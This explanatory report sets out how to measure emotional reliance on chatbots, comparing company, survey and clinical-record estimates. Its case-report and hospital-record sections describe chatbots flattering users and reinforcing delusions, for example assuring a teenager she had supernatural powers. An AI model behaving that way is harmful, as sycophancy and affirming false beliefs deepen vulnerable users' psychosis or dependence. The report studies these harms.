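# How Many People Rely Emotionally on Chatbots? The Estimates and How to Measure Them

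## What counts as emotional reliance, and what would a count of it be?

Most people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini want information or help with a task. Some also turn to them for comfort or company, or to talk over a bad day, and a few come to need them for that. A person relies emotionally on a chatbot if they regularly need it to cope with their feelings and feel distressed or struggle when it is unavailable. Companies, pollsters and academics have published figures that seem to show how common this is, but the highest is more than a hundred times the lowest.

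Three of the estimates range from about 0.15% to 33%. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classifies 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users", meaning that in the past six months they had used a chatbot for at least one of seven purposes, which range from romantic chat to amusing themselves. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

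These figures can all be correct. For example, someone who asked ChatGPT for a few jokes in April counts toward Elon's 27% but not OpenAI's 0.15%.

### Four rungs

The figures become easier to compare once four conditions are kept apart, each more demanding than the one before:

- *Emotional use* is any use of a chatbot for comfort, personal advice, company or talk about feelings, however rare.
- *Emotional attachment* is a felt bond with a chatbot, such as regarding it as a friend or partner, whether or not it does harm.
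- *Emotional reliance* is regularly needing a chatbot to cope with feelings, with distress or difficulty when it is unavailable.
- *Harmful dependence* is emotional reliance that damages a person's relationships, health or obligations, or that the person cannot control.

Suppose a user named Nadia quarrels with her sister, asks ChatGPT how to word an apology, and adds that she feels wretched. That is emotional use, and one conversation in her chat history or one ticked box in a survey is enough to establish it.

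By summer, Nadia has given the chatbot a name and thinks of it as a friend. Attachment is a feeling, so the evidence for it has to come from her. She might declare it in a chat, or tell a pollster that she considers AI a friend, as 31% of companion users in Elon's poll did. Her hours of use would not show whether she is attached, since she might be spending them on a bookkeeping course.

In the autumn she talks to the chatbot after most late shifts to calm down, and when an outage takes it offline she lies awake checking whether it is back. To classify her as reliant, a researcher needs to know both that she turns to the chatbot regularly and that its absence is hard on her. A single chat can include her account of the bad night, but it can hardly show the months of habit around it. Researchers can ask about both in a survey, but respondents may have to imagine the absence. In the Elon survey,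 24% of companion users said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. They were predicting how they would feel, and people often manage well without things they miss.

Suppose that by winter Nadia is turning down friends to stay in with the chatbot, has missed several shifts, and has twice deleted the app and reinstalled it the same day. This is harmful dependence, and most of the evidence for it lies outside the chats, in her work record, her friends' reports or an interview with a clinician. The evidence also has to cover the period before she started using the chatbot, because an earlier depression could explain both the missed shifts and the long nights of typing. Similarly, Gault writes that young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey could not show whether the loneliness came first.

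People do not always progress in order from emotional use to a bond, then reliance, then harm. One respondent to the Elon survey described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings and added, "I don't feel a relationship with it." This is very serious emotional use without a bond. Another, isolated by poor health, wrote, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." This person reports reliance, but nothing in the answer shows that it does harm, and it may well help someone who rarely sees anybody.

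### The same words on different rungs

Published sources do not share this vocabulary, so a figure's label does not reliably show which rung it belongs on. OpenAI's page, for example, covers three of the four rungs. The 0.15% appears under the heading "Emotional reliance on AI". The guidelines behind it are meant to identify concerning patterns, such as exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which would be harmful dependence. But the sentence containing the number refers only to "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". The cautious reading follows that sentence and takes 0.15% as a count of possible strong attachment.

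Elon's figure belongs in the weakest category, emotional use. Its seven purposes include discussing feelings and seeking companionship when lonely, but also entertainment, the most common. Elon University's announcement, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, nevertheless describes the whole 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI. Gallup's 33% is also best read as emotional use. Gault's article describes it in one place as having an AI companion, which suggests a bond, and in another as having used AI as a companion, which need not involve one. Strictly, none of the three figures counts emotional reliance.

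A study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, comes closer to drawing the line. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to rate conversations with Claude for several qualities, each on a scale from none to severe. They rated attachment separately from what they call "reliance and dependency":

| Level | Attachment | Reliance and dependency |
| --- | --- | --- |
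| None | The relationship is functional and about tasks | AI is one resource among many; the user functions normally without it |
| Mild | Comfortable attachment and pleasant routines; self-worth stays independent | Habitual checking or some discomfort without AI; basic functioning holds up |
| Moderate | Strong attachment, with AI standing in for human relationships | Difficulty functioning without AI and distress when it is unavailable |
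| Severe | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | The user cannot function without AI |

The two columns differ in what happens when the person loses access to the chatbot. On these criteria, someone who chats for hours and signs off with endearments but functions normally without access has some degree of attachment and no reliance. Sharma and colleagues give similar instructions for rating a related quality, the habit of treating the AI as an authority. They tell raters not to take heavy usage, enthusiasm or depth of disclosure as automatic signs of a problem.

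The fit with the four rungs is still imperfect. Sharma and colleagues' reliance covers more than feelings. It includes a group of conversations in which people asked Claude before eating or taking medicine, which may have as much to do with health anxiety or muddled routines as with comfort. The columns also overlap at the top, where users who regarded Claude as a spouse and panicked at message limits appear under both headings. The instructions on authority give "I feel better after talking to you" as an example of emotional reliance, but on the four rungs that remark would be evidence only of emotional use.

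### The parts of a prevalence figure

Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has a condition at a given time or during a given period. A prevalence figure therefore depends on a case definition, a denominator and a period.

The case definition is the rule for deciding who has the condition. Choosing a rung settles most of that definition, but researchers must still set a threshold within the rung. Someone who checks for the chatbot out of habit and feels a little uneasy without it is a case if the threshold is "mild" in the table above, but not if it is "moderate".

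The denominator of a percentage is the group it is taken from. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports twice that share among the youngest adults. The two figures differ only because they describe different groups. A percentage of a percentage causes more trouble. In the Elon survey, 27% of adult internet users are companion users, and 31% of those companion users call AI a friend. That is about 8% of adult internet users, so a headline that gives the 31% without mentioning that it covers only companion users makes these people look almost four times as common. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, which contains the Elon survey's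 tables and methods, label the 27% in one place as a share of all US adults, though the people interviewed were internet users.

The period a count covers matters most for things people do now and then. If Nadia had stopped after the quarrel in March, a question about whether she had ever used a chatbot for comfort would count her for life, a question about the past six months would count her until September, and a count of one week's chats would count her only in the week of the quarrel. The denominator of a weekly count is that week's active users, and frequent users make up a larger share of them than of everyone who uses the product. Someone who opens ChatGPT every day is active every week, while someone who opens it once a month is active in about one week in four.

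Estimates also depend on whether they count messages, conversations, users or people. OpenAI's estimate is 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. This fivefold gap would arise if the flagged users wrote about as much as everyone else and one in five of their messages showed the signs. Sharma and colleagues count conversations because privacy restrictions limited them to single chats. Their method can count someone ten times for having ten worrying chats in a week, and it may miss someone whose reliance shows only across many short, ordinary chats.

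Finally, a user is an account on one product, and a person can have accounts on several. Nearly half of the companion users in Elon's survey said they regularly used two or more chatbots. If Nadia wrote her cover letters with ChatGPT and turned to Claude for comfort on bad nights, OpenAI's records would show only the cover letters.

### Errors in sorting and in sampling

Any count also depends on how well its instrument separates cases from non-cases. Companies cannot read hundreds of millions of chats by hand, so they use a classifier, usually a language model with written instructions, to label conversations by type or severity. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Both terms also apply to a questionnaire with a cut-off score.

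*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people or conversations that are true cases. It depends on how common the condition is as well as on the quality of the test, so it can be low when the condition is rare. OpenAI discusses this problem in a footnote to its estimates, using the engineers' terms "precision" for positive predictive value and "recall" for sensitivity. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company adds that it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases.

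Survey results also depend on who answers. In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of being selected, so the pollster can calculate how far off the result might be by chance. An *opt-in panel* consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for payment, and nobody knows what chance a given adult had of being in it. Pollsters try to correct for an unrepresentative panel by matching and weighting. For the Elon survey, the polling firm YouGov matched members of its online panel to census data on gender, age, race and education, then weighted the results on those and other traits. This corrects imbalances in traits the census records, but it does much less about others, such as comfort with new software, and people who are comfortable with new software are probably more likely to use chatbots.

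A company's own records avoid that problem, but they cover only the people who use its products. Sharma and colleagues drew about 1.5 million conversations at random from one week of consumer use of Claude. This is a sound sample of that week's conversations, but it does not represent the adults of any country or the people who use other chatbots.

### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots

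These counts cover two kinds of product. A *companion app*, such as Replika or Character.AI, is sold mainly for friendship, romance or role-play with an AI character. A *general-purpose chatbot*, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is built for many tasks, though people sometimes use it for emotional ones. The categories reflect how companies sell their products, which may differ from how people use them. Among Elon's companion users, 19% had named their chatbot and 16% had customised its personality, but when Rainie and Husser asked which chatbot they used most, 54% said ChatGPT and 1% said Character.AI. Because this group includes people who only wanted amusement, the shares for each chatbot show where emotional use happens but don't establish which chatbots people rely on emotionally.

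There are good reasons to expect reliance on both. After a late shift, Nadia needs something that answers at any hour, responds to what she feels and does not tire of her, and a program built to help with spreadsheets can do all of that. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as severe, some users of Claude, a general-purpose product, refused to contact any human in a crisis and kept the chatbot as their only contact. Others kept memory documents to restore the same persona in each new chat, in effect building their own companion app.

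The percentage of users who rely emotionally on a chatbot depends partly on the kind of product. On a companion app, emotional use is nearly universal because it is what the customers came for, so only a count of stronger forms of reliance is informative. On a general-purpose chatbot, the denominator also includes programmers, students and people looking for recipes. If 10,000 people relied emotionally on a companion app with a million users, and another 10,000 on a general-purpose chatbot with a hundred million, the prevalence would be 1% on the app and 0.01% on the chatbot.

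## What do app downloads and clinical reports tell us?

A download count gives the number of times people installed an app, but not who came to rely on it or came to harm. A clinical report describes one such person in detail, often including the dose of their medication, but doesn't show how many others used the same chatbot and stayed well. Dividing the number of patients by the number of downloads would not give a rate of harm, because companion-app download counts exclude the chatbot that most people in the harm reports used.

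### What a download counts

Appfigures, a company that tracks the app stores, estimated that companion apps had been downloaded 220 million times worldwide by July 2025, including about 60 million times in the first half of that year. Appetizer Mobile (2025) repeats the figure along with Appfigures' definition, which covers apps where people talk to ready-made or user-made characters meant to have a personality. That includes Replika, Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Chai, but not ChatGPT. The total covers Apple's and Google's stores, so it misses people who use companions only on websites.

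Suppose Nadia downloads a companion app in May, opens an account, chats on two evenings and forgets about it. In August she installs the app again on a new phone but doesn't open it. She also downloads a second app, which she deletes before signing up. She never relies on either app, but she adds three downloads to the total, or two if the analytics company filters out repeat installs. She also counts as one registered account, probably for years, since few people close accounts they have stopped using. She counts as a monthly active user for May, because she opened the app at least once that month, and as a daily active user on the two days she chatted.

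Character.AI's numbers are the best sourced, because the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and had to describe its business to a court. Its notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), attributes the bankruptcy to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warns that the platform will close if no buyer wants to run it. Rijo (2026) reviews the filings in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. One motion puts current and past users at about 163 million. The chief executive's sworn declaration gives 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on the app. It also mentions "tens of millions of users", which, as Rijo points out, is consistent with the monthly figure only if it means accounts. The declaration doesn't specify whether the company measured the 12 million before or after it barred under-18s from open-ended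 chats, a change it began in October 2025. A company looking for a buyer has reason to choose its most flattering numbers, though testifying under oath limits how far it can go.

Other totals have no stated source. Robo Rhythms' *AI Companion Apps Crossed $120M in Revenue. April 2026 Market Breakdown* (2026), for example, reports 233 million registered users for Character.AI. That is 70 million more than the company told the court six months later, and an estimate of reliance should not use it.

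### From 100 million downloads to daily users

According to court filings, Character.AI has 12 million monthly users, which is 7.4% of its 163 million current and past users. This percentage is not a true retention rate, because the 163 million includes both people who left years ago and people who joined last month. To calculate a retention rate, a company would take everyone who joined in a given month and count how many were still active a year later. Published retention rates for companion apps are scarce, so the 7.4% can serve as a rough substitute.

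The table uses the 7.4% figure to estimate how many people would still use a companion app daily a year after 100 million downloads, spread over several apps. Its other inputs are assumptions chosen to be plausible.

| Step | Assumption (low to high) | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downloads | | 100m | 100m | 100m |
| First-time installs | 75% of downloads (60% to 90%) | 60m | 75m | 90m |
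| Accounts | 80% of installs (60% to 95%) | 36m | 60m | 86m |
| Monthly users after a year | 7.4% of accounts (4% to 15%) | 1.4m | 4.4m | 12.8m |
| Daily users | 25% of monthly users (15% to 50%) | 0.2m | 1.1m | 6.4m |
| Separate people | 1.25 apps each (1.5 to 1.1) | 0.14m | 0.9m | 5.8m |

In the middle column, fewer than one download in a hundred leads to a daily user of a companion app. The high estimate is about forty times the low one, even though none of the assumptions looks extreme. The funnel is therefore too imprecise for estimating daily use. It is useful mainly as a warning about headlines, since "100 million downloads" could mean only 140,000 daily users.

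The average of two hours a day in Character.AI's declaration probably covers only the days on which a person is active. If it covered every day of the month for all 12 million monthly users, and only a quarter of them opened the app on any given day, that quarter would be averaging eight hours. The other possibility is that far more than a quarter open it daily. Either way, the table only covers daily use, which does not show who needs the app to cope.

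### Why downloads are not a ceiling

Downloads of companion apps don't set a maximum on how many people rely emotionally on chatbots, because people also rely on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports an estimate by the analytics company Sensor Tower that ChatGPT's app had a billion monthly users by June 2026. If one in a thousand of them relied on it emotionally, that would be a million people, slightly more than the 0.9 million separate daily users at the bottom of the table's middle column.

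Download totals for general-purpose chatbots are also much larger. AppTweak's *The most downloaded AI apps in 2025* counts 2.7 billion downloads of the top 500 AI apps that year, 43% of them for ChatGPT and Gemini. That is nearly 1.2 billion downloads for those two apps, more than five times the all-time total for companion apps as of July 2025. Adding them to the companion total would give a rough upper limit on the number of people who rely emotionally on chatbots, but it would be so high that it would rule out almost no estimates.

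*The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a ranking compiled for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, now excludes products designed mainly for sexual content. Moore says this does not mean demand for them has fallen. Some of these products presumably offer an AI girlfriend or boyfriend, so anyone using the rankings to track companion apps over time could mistake the rule change for a decline.

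Reports of harm also point away from companion apps. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot damaged their own or a relative's mental health. ChatGPT appeared in 68% of the accounts, Character.AI in 8% and Replika in one account. This may simply reflect how many people use ChatGPT, but it still fits poorly with the idea that the problem is mainly on companion apps.

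### What the case reports describe

Most published cases concern psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, often through delusions (beliefs the person keeps despite any evidence against them). Newspapers call psychosis involving a chatbot "AI psychosis", but the term is not a diagnosis.

One of the early reports, *You're Not Crazy*, describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She was taking a stimulant for attention-deficit disorder, and her episode followed what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department after a week without sleep, when she was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months.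 The chatbot had assured her that a boy returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and cold symptoms, and the doctors investigated physical causes at length. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media carried coded messages for him. Six weeks of antipsychotic medication had helped little, and by then he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

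Drug use complicates other cases. In *Machine madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) report delusions involving a chatbot in a patient who also had substance-induced psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties whose clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause.

These reports show that severe cases occur and that they can involve long, private conversations, little sleep, and a chatbot that agrees with the user. We can't tell from them what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, notes that most reported cases lack a structured psychiatric assessment or any follow-up, and that none has shown the chatbot to be the cause.

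Reports of chatbot psychosis are also weaker evidence of emotional reliance than their prominence suggests, because someone can believe a chatbot's claims without needing it for comfort. Allan Brooks, for example, spent almost a month in 2025 convinced by ChatGPT that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025) read more than a million words of those conversations, and his account in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* is mainly of a man persuaded of false discoveries. On the four rungs, the case could count as harmful dependence only if Brooks could not stop or needed the chatbot to cope, and delusion alone is not evidence of either.

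The accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied come somewhat closer. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot (20%), with emotional support close behind (18%). Raters found compulsive use in 13% of accounts and delusions in 55%. More than half of the accounts described social isolation, a third described a broken relationship, and four described a death by suicide. Some people's use therefore fits harmful dependence, though they are a minority even here. The raters all had clinical experience but found the material hard to classify. Before a third rater settled disputes, pairs of raters agreed in 71% of accounts on whether delusions were present, and their agreement on addiction was only moderate after correcting for chance.

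### Why nobody can add up the cases

A total of published cases would be hard to interpret. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists 35 "cases", but two of them, an expert commentary and a review article, don't describe a patient. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* relies on media accounts and court documents, so a total could count one person three times if they spoke to a newspaper, sued, and were described in a report by their psychiatrist. In 2026, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

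Individual clinicians' counts have spread more widely than any of these figures. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* traces the often-repeated "dozen patients" to an August 2025 social-media post by Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises what clinicians told the *New York Times*. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions grew during long conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist in California had found chatbot-fed delusions in two of about 30 people she assessed on violent felony charges. That is about 7%, but very few people face such charges.

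Other psychiatrists did not see this. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a large Boston hospital, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. Both accounts can be accurate, because a psychologist who specialises in early psychosis will meet such patients sooner than a general clinic will, and a hospital that becomes known for treating them may attract more.

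### Two searches of psychiatric records

A search of hospital records avoids some of this because it begins with every patient a service has seen. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, had been hearing from chatbot users and worried relatives since 2023, according to the university's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. His group then searched for patients, as the university's *New research* describes.

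Between September 2022 and June 2025, staff at the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region wrote 10.7 million notes about 53,974 patients. Østergaard's group searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten ChatGPT-generated misspellings of each, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes separately, then discussed their disagreements. They judged that chatbot use might have worsened the illness of 38 patients. Eleven of these cases involved delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as understanding a diagnosis or easing loneliness.

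Thirty-eight patients out of 53,974 is 0.07%. (OpenAI's estimate of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is also 0.07%, but it counts something else.) Only 126 of the patients, or 0.23%, had a note that mentioned a chatbot. Far more must have used one, since the median age of the whole group was 27 and ChatGPT was spreading rapidly in those years. The search mostly measured how often staff mentioned chatbots in their notes. It would also have missed a patient devoted to Replika unless the note used one of the search terms.

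The second search was at Vanderbilt, in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the medical centre's records from December 2022 to April 2026 for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) gives the number of records as 578,058. The team kept patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, and three raters read the notes. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports that 73 patients remained, of whom the raters classified 28 as having AI psychosis. Another 17 had used chatbots without any apparent effect, and 28 had delusions about AI but no record of having used a chatbot. If nobody had read the notes, a keyword search would have counted those last 28 as well and doubled the result.

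Vanderbilt gave mental health care to 215,712 people in that period, so the 28 make up 0.013%, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Seventeen of them were in their first episode of psychosis. In 18, the chatbot amplified distorted ideas the patient already had, and the raters thought it had set off new symptoms in only three. Twenty-four cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But more than half of the study period came after the release, and ChatGPT had many more users by then, so the timing is weak evidence that the model contributed.

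The Danish share is more than five times Vanderbilt's, but Østergaard's group included eating disorders, compulsions and self-harm, while Bergson's included only psychosis. Counting only the eleven Danish patients with delusions lowers the share to 0.02%, close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both teams relied on what clinicians happened to write down.

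### Lawsuits and incident lists

Court cases add detail that hospital notes lack, because the parties may have to produce the chat logs. Families have sued several AI companies over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and lawsuits helped to drive investors away from Character.AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight states sued it in October. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and a court may never test them if the parties settle. The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of how many people are affected, because a family's suit usually concerns one person, while a state sues on behalf of its residents and may describe only a few of them.

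Incident lists have a similar problem, because entries can cover different numbers of people. The OECD's monitor of harm from AI lists the Danish study as one incident, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). That entry covers 38 patients, while another may cover only one.

### How a case goes missing

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided for months in a ChatGPT persona she called Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her therapist did not know she was suicidal, and that her parents learned of the chats only months later, when her best friend asked to see her laptop. Her parents decided not to sue, so a search of court dockets would not have found her case, and neither would a search of her therapist's notes. The public knows about her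 because her mother is a journalist and wrote about her death.

A case enters the medical record only if the person seeks care, the chatbot comes up, and the clinician writes it down. Some cases are lost at each stage. People who rely on a chatbot to avoid talking to humans are perhaps the least likely to book an appointment. Patients who do come may not mention the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, finds that use is high and disclosure is low. Some patients say they use a chatbot but don't reveal what they told it.

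Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* describes an American Psychological Association survey in which 77% of psychologists reported having patients who use AI, and 35% had patients who used it as an extra therapist. These are percentages of psychologists, so a psychologist with 40 patients counts toward the 35% even if only one of them uses AI this way. Clinicians can also know that some of their patients use AI without asking each one about it. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) found no standard way of asking that psychiatry had widely adopted. And because there is no diagnosis, hospitals have no code to look up, so both research teams had to search for words.

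Missed and unrecorded cases can change the estimate a lot. If Danish staff learned of half the harmful cases among their patients and recorded half of those, the 38 recorded cases would imply a total of 152, or 0.28% of patients. If they learned of only one in ten and still recorded half, the total would be 760, or 1.4%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Østergaard believes that his group saw "the tip of the iceberg", and he is probably right that the true number is higher, although some of the 38 patients may have become just as ill without a chatbot.

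Press attention changes the number of recorded cases over time, so that number could rise steeply even if the true number stayed the same. Mentions of harmful chatbot use in the Danish notes rose during the study, and Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of the technology. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, the reported harm mostly began between April and September 2025. That timing is consistent with the release of a more flattering version of ChatGPT, but also with the growth in its use.

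### Making the cases countable

If a patient's notes don't mention chatbots, that could mean the patient doesn't use them or that nobody asked, and researchers can't find out which by searching the notes. Clinicians can fix this by asking every patient the same question and recording the answer, including "no".

Hudon and colleagues' framework is a starting point. It covers five topics: what AI the patient uses, why, how attached they are, whether it affects their grip on reality or their safety, and what it does to their daily life. These cover most of what separates emotional use from attachment and harmful dependence. But they designed the framework as an interview guide for use when it seems relevant, and they warn against treating it as a screening test. As an interview guide, it would improve care but wouldn't produce a count, because clinicians would go on asking the patients they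 were already worried about. To produce a count, they would need to ask every patient the same two or three questions, including one about what happens when the chatbot is unavailable.

If a clinic put those questions to all 2,000 of its new patients in a year and 40 said they regularly needed a chatbot and felt distressed without access to one, it could report a prevalence of 2%, and another clinic could check that result among its own patients. Researchers have already surveyed people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital about their chatbot use. Their paper, *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, notes that such estimates for patients are largely absent.

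Chat logs could then help check the answers. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by researchers in San Francisco and at Stanford to compare patients' conversations with their treatment records. The comparison could show whether heavy chatbot use came before or after the symptoms, which doctors' notes seldom show. It would cover only people who had reached a clinic. The companies that run the chatbots hold everyone else's conversations.

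## What do companies find when they classify conversations?

OpenAI and Anthropic have access to their users' chats, so they can look for emotional reliance among people who never see a clinician. Both have used language models to search the chats for signs of attachment or dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment. In a week of Claude conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe reliance in about one in 390 conversations, and severe reliance in about one in 2,500.

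OpenAI counted users, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so the results can't confirm or contradict each other. Both figures are also small enough that rare classification errors could account for much of them.

### From a chat to a percentage

Suppose that the morning after the outage, Nadia tells Claude she lay awake checking whether it was back. Her chat goes through several steps before it is counted in a percentage.

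Researchers start with a written taxonomy that defines each condition, divides it into levels and gives examples. Sharma and colleagues' taxonomy for reliance excludes role-play and doesn't count heavy use alone as dependence. One example of moderate reliance is a person with chronic anxiety who has turned to the AI several times a week for six months. When the AI is unavailable, they manage by texting their partner or doing breathing exercises, though this is harder and takes longer.

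Rating every chat with a large model would be expensive, so a smaller model first discards those that are almost certainly irrelevant. Sharma and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to remove purely technical chats and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 of 1,499,397 conversations (about 7%).

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on seven scales, including attachment and reliance. Nadia's chat would probably be rated as mild or moderate reliance, depending on how much trouble she described.

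People check the model's labels by labelling some of the conversations themselves and comparing the results, but outsiders can seldom do this. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic had Claude answer outside researchers' fixed questions about sampled conversations. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that those researchers never received the raw transcripts.

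The last step is to add up the labels. To get a share of messages or conversations, a company divides the number flagged by the total. To get a share of users, it must also decide how many flagged messages make a flagged user. If one is enough, the chance of wrongly flagging a user rises with each message they send. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000. A user who sends 15 ordinary messages a week then has about a 0.15% chance of being wrongly flagged that week, which is as large as OpenAI's estimate.

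### OpenAI's 0.15%

OpenAI has described its method only in outline. It wrote taxonomies of problems, asked outside experts to review them, and measured how often the problems appeared in real use. Its taxonomy for emotional reliance builds on earlier research, including work with the MIT Media Lab introduced in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). When it announced the estimate, OpenAI did not explain how its classifier worked, how many messages it took to flag a user, or how often a clinician would have agreed with the flag.

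OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment. These estimates cover only attachment, although the taxonomy behind them also describes harm to the user's life. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million accounts.

OpenAI calls this an initial analysis and warns that the numbers "may change materially" as its taxonomies, methods and users' behaviour change. It adds that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. A later drop to 0.10%, for example, could reflect a new definition. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer share. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. At 0.15% that would be about 1.35 million people, but the share may have moved in either direction since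 October 2025.

The same announcement gives another 0.15% figure, for users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that millions of people a week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. That "millions" requires adding the two groups, which gives 2.4 million if nobody is in both. OpenAI notes that the categories overlap, so the combined number is smaller.

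Some of OpenAI's flags will be false alarms, as its comparison with screening for a rare disease implies. Suppose a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 caught every case and wrongly flagged one healthy person in 1,000. Among a million people, it would flag 100 who were sick and about 1,000 who weren't. If strong attachment affects 15 people in 10,000, an equally accurate test of a million people would find 1,500 real cases and still raise about 1,000 false alarms.

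The announcement also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. They did not judge whether the users were attached or dependent, so this rate doesn't measure how well OpenAI identifies such users and can't be used to check the 0.15% figure.

The share of messages flagged is some evidence that the flags aren't just scattered errors. Suppose the average user sends 25 messages a week. A million users then send 25 million messages, of which 0.03%, or 7,500, are flagged. That is an average of five for each of the 1,500 flagged users. Random errors would usually hit a user only once, so the flagged users probably write differently from others. Some may be attached to ChatGPT, though others may be writing a novel about a character who is.

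### One and a half million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues drew their sample from consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Anthropic's summary of the study describes a chart showing the rates by severity. The last column below comes from the number of conversations in the paper's analysis of moderate and severe cases, 4,150 for attachment and 3,850 for reliance.

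| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Moderate or severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attachment | about 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 | 0.28% |
| Reliance and dependency | about 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.26% |

The estimate depends heavily on how severe reliance must be to count. About 0.9% of conversations show some degree of reliance, more than twenty times the 0.04% that show severe reliance.

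A conversation that the taxonomy labels "severe" doesn't always show emotional reliance as the four rungs define it, which requires a regular need. A single crisis can be severe if the person is in extreme distress and rejects all other help, even if they had never used Claude for comfort before. The model can also miss regular reliance, because it receives one transcript at a time. The person with chronic anxiety in the taxonomy's example has six months of history, which the model can only take into account if the user mentions it.

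Most people in the conversations with moderate or severe reliance still had some human support, though with gaps that Claude filled. In about a quarter of these conversations, that support had collapsed. Attached users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner, and the great majority were attached to the AI itself rather than to a character they had invented for it. In one group of severe romantic cases, users stated in over half the conversations that the relationship was real and not role-play. In the rest, a large minority, it may have been fiction.

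#### How good were the labels?

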